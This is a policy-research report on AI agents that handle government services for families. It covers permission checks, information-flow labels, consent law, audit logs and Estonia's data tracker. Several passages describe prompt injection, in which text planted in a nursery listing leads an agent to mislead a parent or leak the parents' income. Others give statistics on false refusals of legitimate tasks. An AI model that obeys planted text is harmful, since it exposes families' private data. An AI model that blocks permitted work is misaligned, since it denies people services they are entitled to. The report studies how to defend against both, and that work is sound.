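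Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools with names and descriptions much like those of useful ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies two further weaknesses. Progent checks tool calls but not what the agent tells the user, so text planted by an attacker might lead the agent to tell a parent that every other nursery was full. Such text could also influence a change to Progent's rules. Progent's solver would detect a change that made the rules more permissive, but that helps only if the person or policy in charge then rejects it.

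A success rate of 1% may still be too high for a public service. If the agents of 20,000 parents read the same nursery's description and the same rate applied, the attack would work on about 200 families. Real attackers can also revise their text after they see what fails.

The test of PAuth measured something slightly different, though its results look even better. Sharma and colleagues wrote 634 calls that didn't match the user's task, such as ones with a changed amount or recipient, instead of letting attackers search for weaknesses. PAuth responded to all of them by asking the user for permission, so a user who approves everything would let the wrong calls through.

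False refusals depended on how precisely the user described the task. PAuth let the agent complete all 100 tasks without further questions when the researchers spelled out every detail, but only 71 with the original wording. One vague task asked the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary" channels without saying which ones. A request to "find a good nursery nearby" would cause the same difficulty.

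Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent rewrite a vague request and have the user sign the new version. But an agent that has already read a planted instruction could include it in the new wording. The design depends on users carefully reviewing each task before they submit it, which someone with a newborn may not have time to do.

### Permissions that are safe apart and unsafe together

An agent can cause serious harm even if nobody attacks it and it makes no forbidden call. Suppose a mother has left her child's violent father, and the population register keeps her new address secret from him. The municipality uses addresses to allocate childcare places, so she lets the agent read hers and include it in the application. The father also has custody and can open the application on the municipality's website, where he reads the address.

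As with the parents' income, the harm comes from combining two permitted steps. Staff at the register can't see where the address goes next, and the municipality may not know that the address is secret.

Splitting the work between agents doesn't necessarily help. If the register's agent can pass messages to the municipality's agent, the address can reach the form even though neither agent has access to both systems. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how several agents' permissions can combine across parts of an organisation, and proposes examining these combinations before deployment.

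Several agents can also together exceed a limit that each of them obeys. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants to buy one item and an agent that gives two sub-agents permission to buy one each. To prevent this, the sub-agents need a shared record where one reserves the purchase before making it. Retries can cause the same problem. If a childcare application times out and the agent rewrites it before trying again, the municipality may not recognise it as the same application.

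A simple defence is to forbid certain pairs of permissions. Noyan tested three such rules, including one that stopped an agent from contacting websites if it could also read uploaded files. When the rules applied to every permission a department's role allowed, they blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of legitimate tasks in three of the six departments. But 56 of the 57 blocked tasks didn't use both permissions in the forbidden pair. A system that blocked an agent only when it tried to use both would have avoided nearly all these refusals, but Noyan didn't test one.

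*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a limit that depends on what an agent has already done. It forbids an agent from combining three things in one session: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and the power to send information or change records. The system keeps each one in the agent's history even after withdrawing the permission, because the agent may still have the information. Sub-agents inherit that history.

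Each step towards the forbidden combination makes further permissions more expensive. If φ is the share of the three that the session already has, the system multiplies the cost by

**s = 1 / (1 − φ)**

The multiplier is 1.5 for one of the three and 3 for two. It would be infinite for all three, so the system refuses that combination. Each permission uses up part of the agent's limited budget, which a separate system enforces. An agent has no reason of its own to save that budget, so its developers would also have to design it to prefer permissions that use less of it. This is still a proposal, and nobody has yet shown how well it works in practice.

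The birth task would break this rule. The agent reads descriptions written by nurseries, handles the family's private data and submits forms, so it would have to work in separate sessions. One could read the descriptions and present a list to the parent, without access to private data. Another could submit the application after the parent had chosen a nursery, without seeing the descriptions. This would stop the nursery's planted line from reaching the session that held the parents' income. It wouldn't protect the mother's address, though, because copying it into the form requires only access to private data and the power to submit.

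### Tracking data from source to destination

To protect the address in the mother's case, a system has to know where it came from and who will be able to read it. Computer scientists call this information-flow control.

1. The register sends the address with a label that lists who may see it: the mother, the register and the municipality's childcare officials.
2. The system puts the same label on anything the agent derives from the address, such as a postcode or a draft application.
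3. The municipality states who can read each field of its form.
4. Before the agent submits the form, a program compares the two lists. The father can read the address field but isn't on the label, so the program stops the submission.

The municipality could then provide a separate field that only its officials can read. Banning use of the address in any form would also have protected the mother, but it would have prevented her from applying for a place.

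Labels can also record whether information comes from a trusted source. A nursery's description may help the parent choose, but it shouldn't determine which personal data goes into the form. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes two systems that apply these ideas. CaMeL separates planning from data processing and tracks which values each new value depends on. Fides tracks labels for secrecy and trustworthiness throughout the agent's work.

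Both methods have drawbacks. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and affects how well it completes tasks, while Fides needs someone to label the data sources in advance. In government, the register would have to label protected addresses correctly, and every municipality would have to describe who can read its forms. If a municipality later started sharing applications with both parents but didn't update its description, the agent would still be allowed to enter a protected address.

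Deciding how far a label should spread is also difficult. If the agent applies to the nursery nearest the mother's home, the father can work out roughly where she lives from the choice of nursery. A strict system would treat the choice as secret and block the application. Someone would then have to authorise disclosing the choice, and the mother might prefer a nursery near her work. Once a language model has read the address, anything it writes might reveal something about the address. A very cautious system could label so much text that the agent couldn't send anything.

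When departments can predict a data flow, keeping the data away from the agent is simpler, as with the income figure. The register can send the address straight to the municipality's restricted field. Tracking would still be useful for combinations nobody foresaw, though these are also the hardest to label in advance.

### What laboratory tests leave out

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed 1,304 papers about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to test agents. A language model helped them classify the papers, and experts validated the method. They looked for benchmarks that:

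- tested whole processes in which later steps depend on earlier ones;
- used realistic tasks and data;
- covered work that public bodies do or that has to meet the same requirements;
- reported cost and fairness as well as success.

No benchmark met all the criteria. The largest gaps were in relevance to the public sector and in measures beyond simple success. The criteria come from theories of public administration, so a benchmark that fails one of them can still be useful for a narrower question. ToolPrivBench, for instance, is useful for studying how agents react to errors, although its tools are simulated. But a department can't treat a good score as evidence that an agent is ready to handle a family's claim.

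Fairness matters particularly for false refusals, because an overall rate that looks acceptable can hide a high rate for a small group. If 5% of families have unusual circumstances, and a system wrongly refuses 21% of them and 1% of other families, the overall rate is only 2%.

Cost may be less of an obstacle, at least for checking permissions. Sharma and colleagues found that translating a task into rules cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model. If all four departments did this for a birth, the total would be about 15 cents with the most expensive model. That figure excludes the much larger job of adapting their systems and handling the refusals.

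Simulated tools also behave as their designers intended, which real government systems don't always do. In the Canadian case study, some reply actions in a ticketing system closed people's cases. A program that checked permissions would have approved every reply. Researchers can find such effects only by testing the department's actual software with the people who maintain it.

A department could begin by running the checks without enforcing them. In this observe-only mode, as Noyan calls it, the system records what it would have refused. Officials would handle the claims as usual and compare the record with the permissions each case turned out to need. They could then measure false refusals among real families, including unusual ones, before the checks could affect any of them. This wouldn't show how well the system resists attacks, so the department would still need security specialists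 to attack a copy containing no real records.

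## When is a citizen's permission enough?

An agent can stay within its seven permissions and still act wrongly if the person who granted them had no right to do so. The parent can approve a request with one tap, but may have had no real choice, may have misunderstood the request, or may have approved the use of someone else's data. Even a valid approval doesn't settle whether a claim the agent files is legally the parent's own.

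### Consent given to a public authority

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation use personal data only on one of six legal grounds. One is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. GDPR.eu's *Recital 43 Freely given consent* reproduces a passage from the regulation's preamble that advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, "in particular where the controller is a public authority". The controller is the body that decides why and how to use the data. For example, a parent who needs money for a baby can hardly refuse when the benefits agency asks for consent to use their data.

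The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, allows some exceptions. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) gives the example of a landowner who needs permits from a municipality and a provincial government that both ask for the same details. They may merge her files with her consent if merging is optional and they would otherwise process the two applications separately. By the same reasoning, a parent could freely consent to the tax authority sending an income figure if uploading a payslip instead led to the same benefit. The choice would be much less free if the payslip route took three months longer.

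According to the EDPB, consent also doesn't justify collecting data that the stated purpose doesn't require. If a parent ticked a box for all 100 operations, that still wouldn't make it lawful to collect data the task doesn't need.

European governments usually need a ground other than the citizen's permission for sharing data between departments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends putting regular sharing into legislation. The EDPS's *Opinion 8/2017* describes two suitable grounds.

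- Legal obligation: a law requires the tax authority to supply the figure. This gives the departments certainty but little discretion.
- Public task: a law gives a department a task that requires the data, and may let it decide whether to share. The person concerned has a right to object.

Zouagui (2025), in *From Consent to Explicit Request*, explains that German law used to let authorities exchange evidence if the user consented, but a 2024 amendment replaced consent with the public task as the legal ground. The EU's Once-Only Technical System still requires the citizen's explicit request, but the request no longer counts as consent. Zouagui argues that a simple click isn't explicit enough, and that the user must also learn which authority is asking, what evidence it wants and that the exchange is voluntary.

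The parent's request still matters because a law can allow the tax authority to send income figures to the benefits agency, but only the parent can decide that this agent should make this claim. Keeping the request separate from the legal basis for sharing data also makes it safer for the parent to change their mind. If the agency relied on consent, it would lose its legal basis for using the income figure when a parent withdrew consent halfway through the claim. When it relies on its public task instead, it can still finish the claim after the parent dismisses the agent.

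A European Commission proposal from November 2025 would amend both the GDPR and the regulation behind the once-only system, according to a joint opinion by the EDPB and EDPS. American law relies more readily on consent, since the Privacy Act makes a person's written agreement the starting point for disclosure.

### How people answer permission requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

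Anthropic used these results to justify making its checker the default. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and might have read more carefully if their own bank accounts had been at stake. But independent evidence also shows that constant prompts wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

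Parents are more like the participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). None of the 113 participants worked in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another saw only the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them, and a third set rules in advance. The rules covered spending, sending, deleting and private data, and each could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

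The group with rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the group that had to approve every action. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when the agent asked. For example, when the agent asked 23 people for permission to read their bank transactions, 15 agreed. That share exaggerates the problem because it leaves out ten people who had already chosen "never". Across the whole group, the agent read the transactions of 17 out of 35 people (49%), compared with 35% in the group that had to approve every action. Yan also filled up the group with rules after the random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

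People also find it hard to tell which data a task needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people what an imaginary assistant could share, and nobody made the right choice for every item. When participants wrongly believed the assistant needed some data, they shared it 78% of the time. They also withheld data the assistant did need, such as a child's name, which they withheld in 65% of requests for it. Without that name, the birth task would stop at the first department.

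Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict each person's choices, and it was right 85% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would correctly predict all seven permissions for a birth for only about 32% of families. A prediction also isn't consent under the GDPR, which requires a statement or clear action from the person.

Better permission prompts help people decide what to approve. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent had copied the raw invoices into the attachment. An ordinary prompt showed an approved recipient and a harmless-looking file name.

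| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

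The nursery's planted line would create the same kind of problem. "Send the childcare application?" looks harmless. The parent would have a reason to refuse if the request said, "This application contains your income, which you said only the benefits agency may use." Most of the improvement in the study came from showing more facts. The study had only 20 people per group, so the researchers couldn't be sure that the combined statement worked better than the log. People still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

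### One broad approval or many small ones

Recital 43 supports separate approvals, because it presumes that consent isn't free if people can't agree separately to different uses of their data where that would be appropriate. A single button for "everything to do with the baby" would fail this test. But the studies suggest that a parent who gets a prompt at every step will soon stop reading the prompts.

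In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found much the same dilemma in the commercial agents, which often made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

A standard mandate, shown once as a list, would let the parent make separate choices with few interruptions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that its agent presented, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This is only weak support for a list, since users may reject a plan because it is badly designed rather than unsafe. After choosing from the list, the parent could separately confirm the few steps that are hard to undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible.

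Yan's results also suggest that the agent shouldn't be able to simply ask the parent for an eighth permission, because a tired parent will probably agree. The authorisation server could instead refuse by default and let the parent add the permission later from a separate screen. Families with unusual needs would have to do more work, but a planted instruction couldn't make the agent show a tired parent a convincing request.

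### The other parent's income

The first parent can't give away the second parent's privacy, however carefully they read the list. Yet some systems already let people give human helpers access to their relatives' data. Residents of Luxembourg can appoint someone to use the government portal MyGuichet.lu for them. According to Guichet.lu's *Digital power of attorney*, that person can also see population register data about the resident's parents, children and spouse.

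Separate mandates from both parents work well for couples who cooperate. But if the family would lose its benefit when the second parent refuses, that parent's agreement isn't freely given either, so the departments still need a legal ground for the exchange. A mother who has left a violent partner also shouldn't have to ask him for a mandate.

A legal duty avoids both difficulties. The law could require the tax authority to give the benefits agency both parents' incomes whenever the agency receives a valid claim. The agent would never need to see the figures. The departments would first have to confirm who the parents are. Otherwise, someone could name a stranger as the other parent to find out whether the stranger was poor.

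The tax authority could disclose even less by answering only yes or no, as Britain already does by post. Someone who can't get the information from a partner can ask HM Revenue and Customs whether the partner has the higher income. According to the government guide *High Income Child Benefit Charge*, the reply is only "yes" or "no". The couple must live together or have separated during the relevant tax year.

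Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal something about another person's income. Suppose a benefit is for couples who earn less than £60,000 between them. If the first parent earns £25,000 and the answer is "below the limit", that parent learns that the other earns less than £35,000. An agent that could choose the limit could halve the possible range with each question, so seven answers could narrow an income between £0 and £128,000 to a £1,000 range. The limit therefore has to come from the benefit's rules, and the tax authority should refuse repeated questions about the same claim.

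Some benefits can't be calculated from a yes or no answer. In Britain, a parent who earns over £60,000 pays back 1% of Child Benefit for every £200 above that amount, and all of it from £80,000. If the tax authority disclosed only the percentage, anyone who saw 38% could work out that the parent earns about £67,600. A percentage that changed only once every £5,000 would reveal less. The formula that legislators choose for a benefit therefore affects how private parents' incomes can be.

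### When the agent's filing binds the parent

The law of representation determines when one person's acts bind another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a representative may have actual authority, which the principal has granted, or ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that the representative may act. Principals trying to escape liability usually argue that they never appointed the representative or that the representative exceeded the authority they gave.

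A parent who shares a login can make either argument only weakly, because the benefits agency can't tell the agent from the parent. With a recorded mandate, the parent could point to the limit that the agent broke, and the agency could have checked that limit first. SpruceID's *When an AI Agent Acts on Behalf of a Resident* warns that the gap between a valid login and real authorisation affects whether agents' submissions are legally valid. SpruceID sells digital identity systems, so it has an interest in the problem.

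Software doesn't fit this law neatly. Under the American definition quoted in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a representative must agree to act for the principal and under the principal's control, and software can't agree. Lawyers could instead treat the agent as a tool, so that whatever it submits is the parent's own act, like a letter typed on a computer. The parent would then be responsible even for a claim that a planted instruction had altered. If lawyers applied the rules of representation by analogy, the parent would be responsible only for acts that the mandate covers, or that the parent led the department to believe it covers.

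Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* combines the two approaches. It describes the agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will, but argues that users are bound only if the agent has a valid mandate and the users had a chance to review, correct and confirm. That analysis concerns online contracts, and a benefit claim isn't a contract. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) finds that the debate relies heavily on common law, the tradition of most English-speaking countries. The debate's conclusions may not hold in civil-law countries such as Germany.

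In Luxembourg, a resident is liable for what a human helper does in their name, but can seek damages from the helper. An AI agent has no money to pay damages, so the resident would have to pursue the company that supplied it. If the government supplied the agent, a 2024 Canadian case suggests that the government should be responsible for it. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information that its chatbot gave a customer, according to the Australian law firm Thomson Geer. The case is only an analogy, because it concerned a private company.

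One way to divide responsibility would be to place each loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it.

| What went wrong | Who bears the loss first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parent signed a false statement | The parent | The parent had the chance to correct it |
| The agent exceeded a mandate that the department could have checked | The department | It could have refused the request |
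| The parent's own agent made an error within its mandate | The parent, who can then claim from the supplier | The parent chose the agent |
| The government's agent made an error | The government | It chose, tested and ran the agent |

No official guidance has settled the matter. In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report with its "early thoughts" on agentic AI and data protection, but the report is explicitly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. Estonia's planned agent code would help identify who acted for whom, but would leave liability and other issues unresolved, according to DigiconAsia.

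### Acts that need a personal signature

An agent that fills in a Child Benefit form by simply naming whichever parent is logged in makes a decision that can affect both parents' finances for years. In Britain, only one person can claim Child Benefit for a child. According to *Child benefit tax trap warning for separated couples*, the claimant is the person who completes and signs the form, even if their partner receives the money. LITRG's *Is your ex-partner receiving child benefit for your child?* (2023) describes separated parents who received large tax bills because they were still the legal claimants, although the payments had gone to their former partners. Claiming can also bring credits towards a State Pension, which may matter most to a parent who has stopped work.

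The parent should therefore sign personally when an act declares facts to be true, gives up a right or would be hard to reverse. In the birth example, this covers the child's name and the benefit claim. The childcare application could go ahead without a signature if the parent has chosen the nursery and can still withdraw. Signing has to involve a step that the agent can't perform, such as entering a PIN on another device.

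Departments already restrict human representatives in similar ways. Since January 2026, accountants in Latvia have needed a power of attorney to sign and submit documents electronically, according to *Empowerment and representation in the digital environment*. In Britain, authorised agents can't use the online service to opt out of Child Benefit payments. A department would need a good reason to let software do what it forbids a professional to do.

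### People who cannot delegate for themselves

In the birth example, the baby can't give anyone a mandate. The law makes the parents the child's representatives, and the agent's authority comes from theirs. Adults under guardianship are in a similar position. The guardian's powers come from a decision by a court or another authority, so a mandate system has to accept that decision in place of the person's own approval and check which acts it covers.

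Luxembourg has a separate role for guardians on MyGuichet.lu, and its rule that principals are liable for their helpers doesn't apply to people under guardianship. But its digital power of attorney covers every eligible service, and nobody can currently narrow it, so an adult who manages their own money and only needs help with forms would have to give the helper access to all of those services. The power of attorney has a time limit of one to 12 months, according to Guichet.lu's *Principal*, and the helper must accept the role before it takes effect.

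An agent could save guardians a lot of time, particularly professionals who act for dozens of people. But each request would have to name one person and one guardianship order, so that the agent couldn't mix up different people's permissions. The person may also be unable to notice a mistake. MyGuichet.lu notifies residents when a helper submits something, but for someone under guardianship, a notice might also have to go to the court or an independent relative.

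Britain is more restrictive. Appointees, who manage benefits for people who can't manage their own, can't opt out of Child Benefit payments online and have to phone or write. This is slower, but it lets an official ask questions before someone gives up another person's income.

Some people lose the capacity to make decisions after giving a mandate. In England, an ordinary power of attorney then ends, while a lasting one can continue. An agent might keep filing claims for months without anyone telling it that the person has lost capacity. A short expiry period limits this risk, but someone who is ill may then lose help when they need it most.

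### What the positions still dispute

Supporters of all four positions could accept that a law should permit the exchange of data and that a parent should sign the claim. They disagree most about families who never ask. Supporters of a central platform think a legal task is enough for the state to find these families and prepare their claims. Those who favour mandates want an agent to wait for a request. Those who want each department to check requests would let each department decide which acts need a signature. Supporters of strict separation trust a parent who hands over a document more than one who taps a screen.

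Researchers could test part of this by randomly assigning new parents to approve one list, answer a prompt for each step or set rules in advance. Each group would also receive a request for an eighth permission that the task didn't need and that gave no real access. With about 350 parents in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% approval in one group and 30% in another. They should also count how many families finish their claims, because a screen might reduce unnecessary approvals by making parents give up.

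Only legislators or courts can settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake, and they could do so before agents file many claims. Whether the state should act for a family that has never asked depends partly on values. A trial could measure how many more families would receive the benefit, but voters might still disagree about whether that justifies searching the records of families who would rather be left alone.

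## Can records of an agent's actions expose and correct misuse?

To decide who is liable for an agent's mistake, investigators first need to know what the agent did. This requires an audit trail, a record of who did what, on whose behalf, under which permission and when. Some officials may hope that a good audit trail would let them give agents wider permissions, since they could review the agents' actions later and reverse the bad ones.

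Records can help correct misuse only when the harm is reversible. A benefits agency can pay a claim it wrongly refused, but no one can undo the disclosure of a mother's address to her violent former partner. Broad permissions also make an audit trail harder to use. If the parent's mandate covers seven operations, a program can flag any other operation. If the agent may use all 100 operations, it has permission for everything it does, so a reviewer has to judge each access from its context.

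### What one record has to contain

SpruceID advises agencies to log each action as it happens, under both the agent and the principal. In the birth example, the tax authority could write the following record when the agent reads the first parent's income.

| Field | Entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The first parent, under a code that the tax authority can match to a name | Telling the parent what the agent did for them |
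| Agent and version | The parent's assistant, version 4.2, and the company that runs it | Finding other families who used a faulty version |
| Mandate | Number 1047, permission to read income | Checking which limits applied |
| Department | Tax authority | Knowing who answered |
| Data or action | Read total taxable income for last year, from the second version of the tax record | Finding decisions that relied on a figure the authority later corrected |
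| Purpose | Benefit claim 8821 for this child | Checking that the claim exists |
| Time | 4 May, 10:14:07 | Checking that the mandate was still valid |
| Result | Answered with one figure | Telling an answer from a refusal or an error |

The record leaves out the income, because otherwise the log would become a second tax database. A hash of the figure would not hide it, since a thief could quickly compute the hash of every whole number up to 200,000 and find the match. A keyed hash would prevent this as long as the key stayed secret. The authority should also log requests it refuses. If an agent attempts 50 forbidden operations, someone should find out why, even though the checks stopped all of them.

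### Linking the records of four departments

Each department writes its own records, so an investigator needs a way to link them. The agent could send the same case number with every request, and each record could list the earlier records it relied on. The investigator could then trace the benefits agency's record of a claim back to the tax authority's record of the income figure.

A person who misuses data may also try to edit the log. To make this visible, the department can compute a code for each record from the record itself and the previous code:

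**hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)**

Each record in the log has a code, computed by hashing the record together with the previous record's code, so a change to record 40 changes its code and every later one. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so the department has to send the latest code to an outside body every few minutes. X-Road's message log relies on outside timestamps for a similar reason.

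These codes reveal changes to the log, but not an access that was never entered in it. Comparing the log with another organisation's can reveal such an access. Statsenko's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *State Registry Data Access Notifications for Estonian eID Holders*, gives an example. Statsenko asked Finland for a criminal record extract, and the Finnish registry mentioned in an email that it had also requested one from Estonia. The log that Estonia's E-File system shows to the people concerned had no entry for that request. This is a single case, and Estonia may have recorded the exchange elsewhere, but Statsenko would not have noticed the gap if the Finnish registry hadn't mentioned its request.

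### Tracing a wrong decision

Suppose a clerk enters the wrong year of birth for a newborn, so the child appears to be a year old. The benefits agency refuses a payment for newborns, and the municipality puts the child on the waiting list for toddlers. With linked records, the departments could correct this as follows.

1. The parent questions the refusal. The benefits agency's record leads back to the date of birth and to the version of the register entry that contained it.
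2. The population register compares the entry with the hospital's notice and corrects the year.
3. The register searches its log for everyone who received the wrong date, and finds the municipality and the parent's agent.
4. The benefits agency makes the payment, the municipality moves the child to the right list, and the agent replaces its copy of the date.
5. Each department records the correction and tells the parent.

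Without the search in the third step, the parent might not discover the municipality's mistake for months. Some of the damage may be permanent even if the search reveals the mistake. If another child has already taken the last nursery place for babies, the municipality can't fairly take that place away, so it can only offer the family the next one or compensate them.

### The American duty to record disclosures

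Since the 1970s, the US Privacy Act has generally required an agency that discloses a person's record to note the date, nature and purpose of the disclosure and the recipient's name and address. The agency must keep the note for at least five years, or for as long as it keeps the record if that is longer. If it later corrects the record, it must tell the recipients listed in its notes. The person can also ask to see the notes, except those about disclosures made at the request of law enforcement.

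The duty doesn't cover use by an agency's own employees who need the record for their work. A benefits agency's agent could therefore search the agency's own files without creating any such note. The Act also doesn't require agencies to note which program made the request or which version was running. And since each agency keeps its own notes, a parent who wants to see all the notes has to ask every agency.

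Agencies have not always followed the Act's rules on disclosure. In 2003, the Government Accountability Office surveyed 25 agencies and estimated 71% compliance with the duty to check that information is accurate and complete before disclosing it outside the federal government. The estimate is old, relies on the agencies' own answers and doesn't measure how well they kept records. Still, it suggests that someone needs to check whether agencies follow a legal duty to keep records.

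### What Estonians can see

Estonia lets people look up many of these records in one place. Its data tracker has been on the state portal, eesti.ee, since 2017 and in a mobile app since late 2025. It covers 22 databases, whose owners joined voluntarily, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). People who log in can see when an organisation used their data and which database it used, along with a short description.

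The descriptions vary in quality. Statsenko reproduces an official example of good practice, which records that a named doctor viewed a numbered prescription. But Statsenko's own list was full of entries like "personal data by personal code", which gave no reason for the access. The University of Tartu's *Tracking personal data usage in Estonian information systems*, a proposal for student research, adds that users may not be able to see which data fields an organisation queried, or whether an employee or an automated system made the query.

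The tracker also didn't notify people of new entries, so Statsenko built a phone app that did. In August 2025, the app reported some accesses from May that had not appeared before. That is one person's experience, but a three-month delay could matter to a parent who has only a few weeks to appeal.

AI agents create another problem because the portal lets users hide their own queries by removing entries that contain their personal code. If an agent used the parent's login, its queries would carry the parent's code, so a parent who hid their own queries would also hide all the agent's queries. Adding a field for Estonia's planned agent code would solve this, provided the agent used the code.

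### Misuse that the tracker revealed

The tracker exposed a widespread fault soon after its launch. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reported that when a family doctor opened a patient's data, the system automatically retrieved the patient's close relatives and their personal codes. People who had not had an appointment saw that doctors had accessed their data. Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate said many institutions' systems always used the broader query, even for services that didn't need data about relatives. The systems had excess authority, and citizens helped to find it because they knew whether they had been to the doctor.

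According to Daily Baltic, Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, told the public broadcaster that the tracker had helped identify several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. The article gives no details, so it's hard to judge whether citizens or officials noticed the problems. RIA's *Data tracker* says the tracker also comes with a tool that lets a database's owner audit its own staff's queries.

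### The bill to extend the tracker

On 26 November 2026, the Estonian government approved a bill to extend the tracker to about 300 databases, including those used by the police and the Internal Security Service. Parliament still has to pass it. Statsenko counted about 1,100 government databases in use in 2025, though some hold no personal data.

The July draft of the bill, *Avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2026), would require databases connected to X-tee, Estonia's data exchange layer, to join the tracker from January 2028, with several exceptions.

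- Databases don't have to join if they contain no Estonian personal codes or exist to carry out an international agreement.
- Systems that hold state secrets don't have to use X-tee and so fall outside the duty, as Sepp, Aas and colleagues (2026) explain in the draft's explanatory memorandum.
- Departments can withhold restricted entries until the restriction ends.

The November bill also allows temporary secrecy where disclosure could harm criminal proceedings or national security, according to Teige in *When Police Searches Stay Hidden*. Pakosta said people under surveillance would learn of it after the proceedings ended.

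Under the July draft, the department requesting data must send the entry to the tracker and decides whether to withhold it. The department supplying the data may send its own entry, but people can see it only if the requesting department hasn't restricted it. A requesting department that misused data would therefore control what the person sees about the misuse. An outside auditor would have to compare both departments' logs to catch an entry that the requesting department had left out or hidden without good reason.

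The tracker could also miss what happens inside a department. The finance ministry's IT centre (RmIT) argued in a 2025 letter, *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele*, that the tracker should cover officials as well as queries sent through X-tee. The same gap would matter for a benefits agency's agent that reads only the agency's own files.

### The arithmetic of finding rare misuse

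Auditors can't read every record, so they often check a random sample. If one access in 2,000 is improper and auditors recognise every improper access they see, their chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* records is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ. That is about 39% for 1,000 records, and they would need about 6,000 records for a 95% chance. If they recognise only half of the improper accesses they see, the chance with 1,000 records falls to about 22%.

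Alerts can find much more. Suppose agents make a million accesses a year, 500 of them improper, and a program flags any access that doesn't match an open claim. Suppose it catches 80% of the improper accesses and wrongly flags 0.5% of the proper ones. Suppose also that 4% of people affected by an improper access check their own records, and half of those recognise the problem.

| Method | Records that staff review | Improper accesses found, on average |
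|---|---|---|
| Small random sample | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Larger random sample | 5,400 | 2.7 |
| Alerts | 5,400 | 400 |
| Citizens checking their own records | Only those that people ask about | 10 |

The alerts find far more misuse than random samples do, although about 13 out of 14 alerts are false. But a rule catches only the kinds of misuse its designers thought of. If the nursery's planted line leads the agent to copy the parents' income into a childcare application, the agent's earlier access to the income still matches a genuine claim, so it triggers no alert. Random samples can reveal problems that nobody predicted, and they let auditors estimate how common misuse is.

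Agents tend to repeat their mistakes, which helps auditors. An official who looks up a neighbour leaves one strange entry, whereas a faulty update can affect thousands of families in the same way. Suppose all 500 improper accesses come from one new version of an agent, which makes 5,000 accesses in total. Auditors who check 30 of that version's records have a 96% chance of finding at least one improper access. They can then use the version number to find the rest.

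### Citizens as auditors

Citizens know things that auditors don't, such as whether they saw a doctor in May. But few may check the records. Pope (2020) reported in *Trust and accountability patterns in digital government* that Estonia's data tracker had about 30,000 visits a month. Even if every visit came from a different person, that would be only about 2% of the population. Anyone who found something odd had to email the department concerned, because there was no central process for queries. Pope called such trackers "power user" tools and asked whether they were enough.

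Luukas Ilves told Pope that transparency works even if only 0.01% of people use it, because officials know that auditors will discover improper access. In Estonia, 0.01% is about 140 people. If 500 improper accesses affected residents at random, the chance that those 140 people included at least one victim would be about 5%. So if Ilves is right, the tracker works mainly by discouraging misuse rather than by helping citizens catch it.

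Maarja Kirss of the Data Protection Inspectorate also sees deterrence as one of the tracker's main benefits. In *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse*, Kirss told Plantera that penalties are typically no more than €100, and that what matters is that officials know the system logs their actions. This knowledge could plausibly deter a doctor tempted to look up a neighbour, though Kirss gave no measurement of the effect. It doesn't deter an AI agent in the same way, because the agent has no reputation to lose and may be following a planted instruction. A government could still deter the company that supplies the agent, for example by fining it or withdrawing the agent's access.

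### What happened and why

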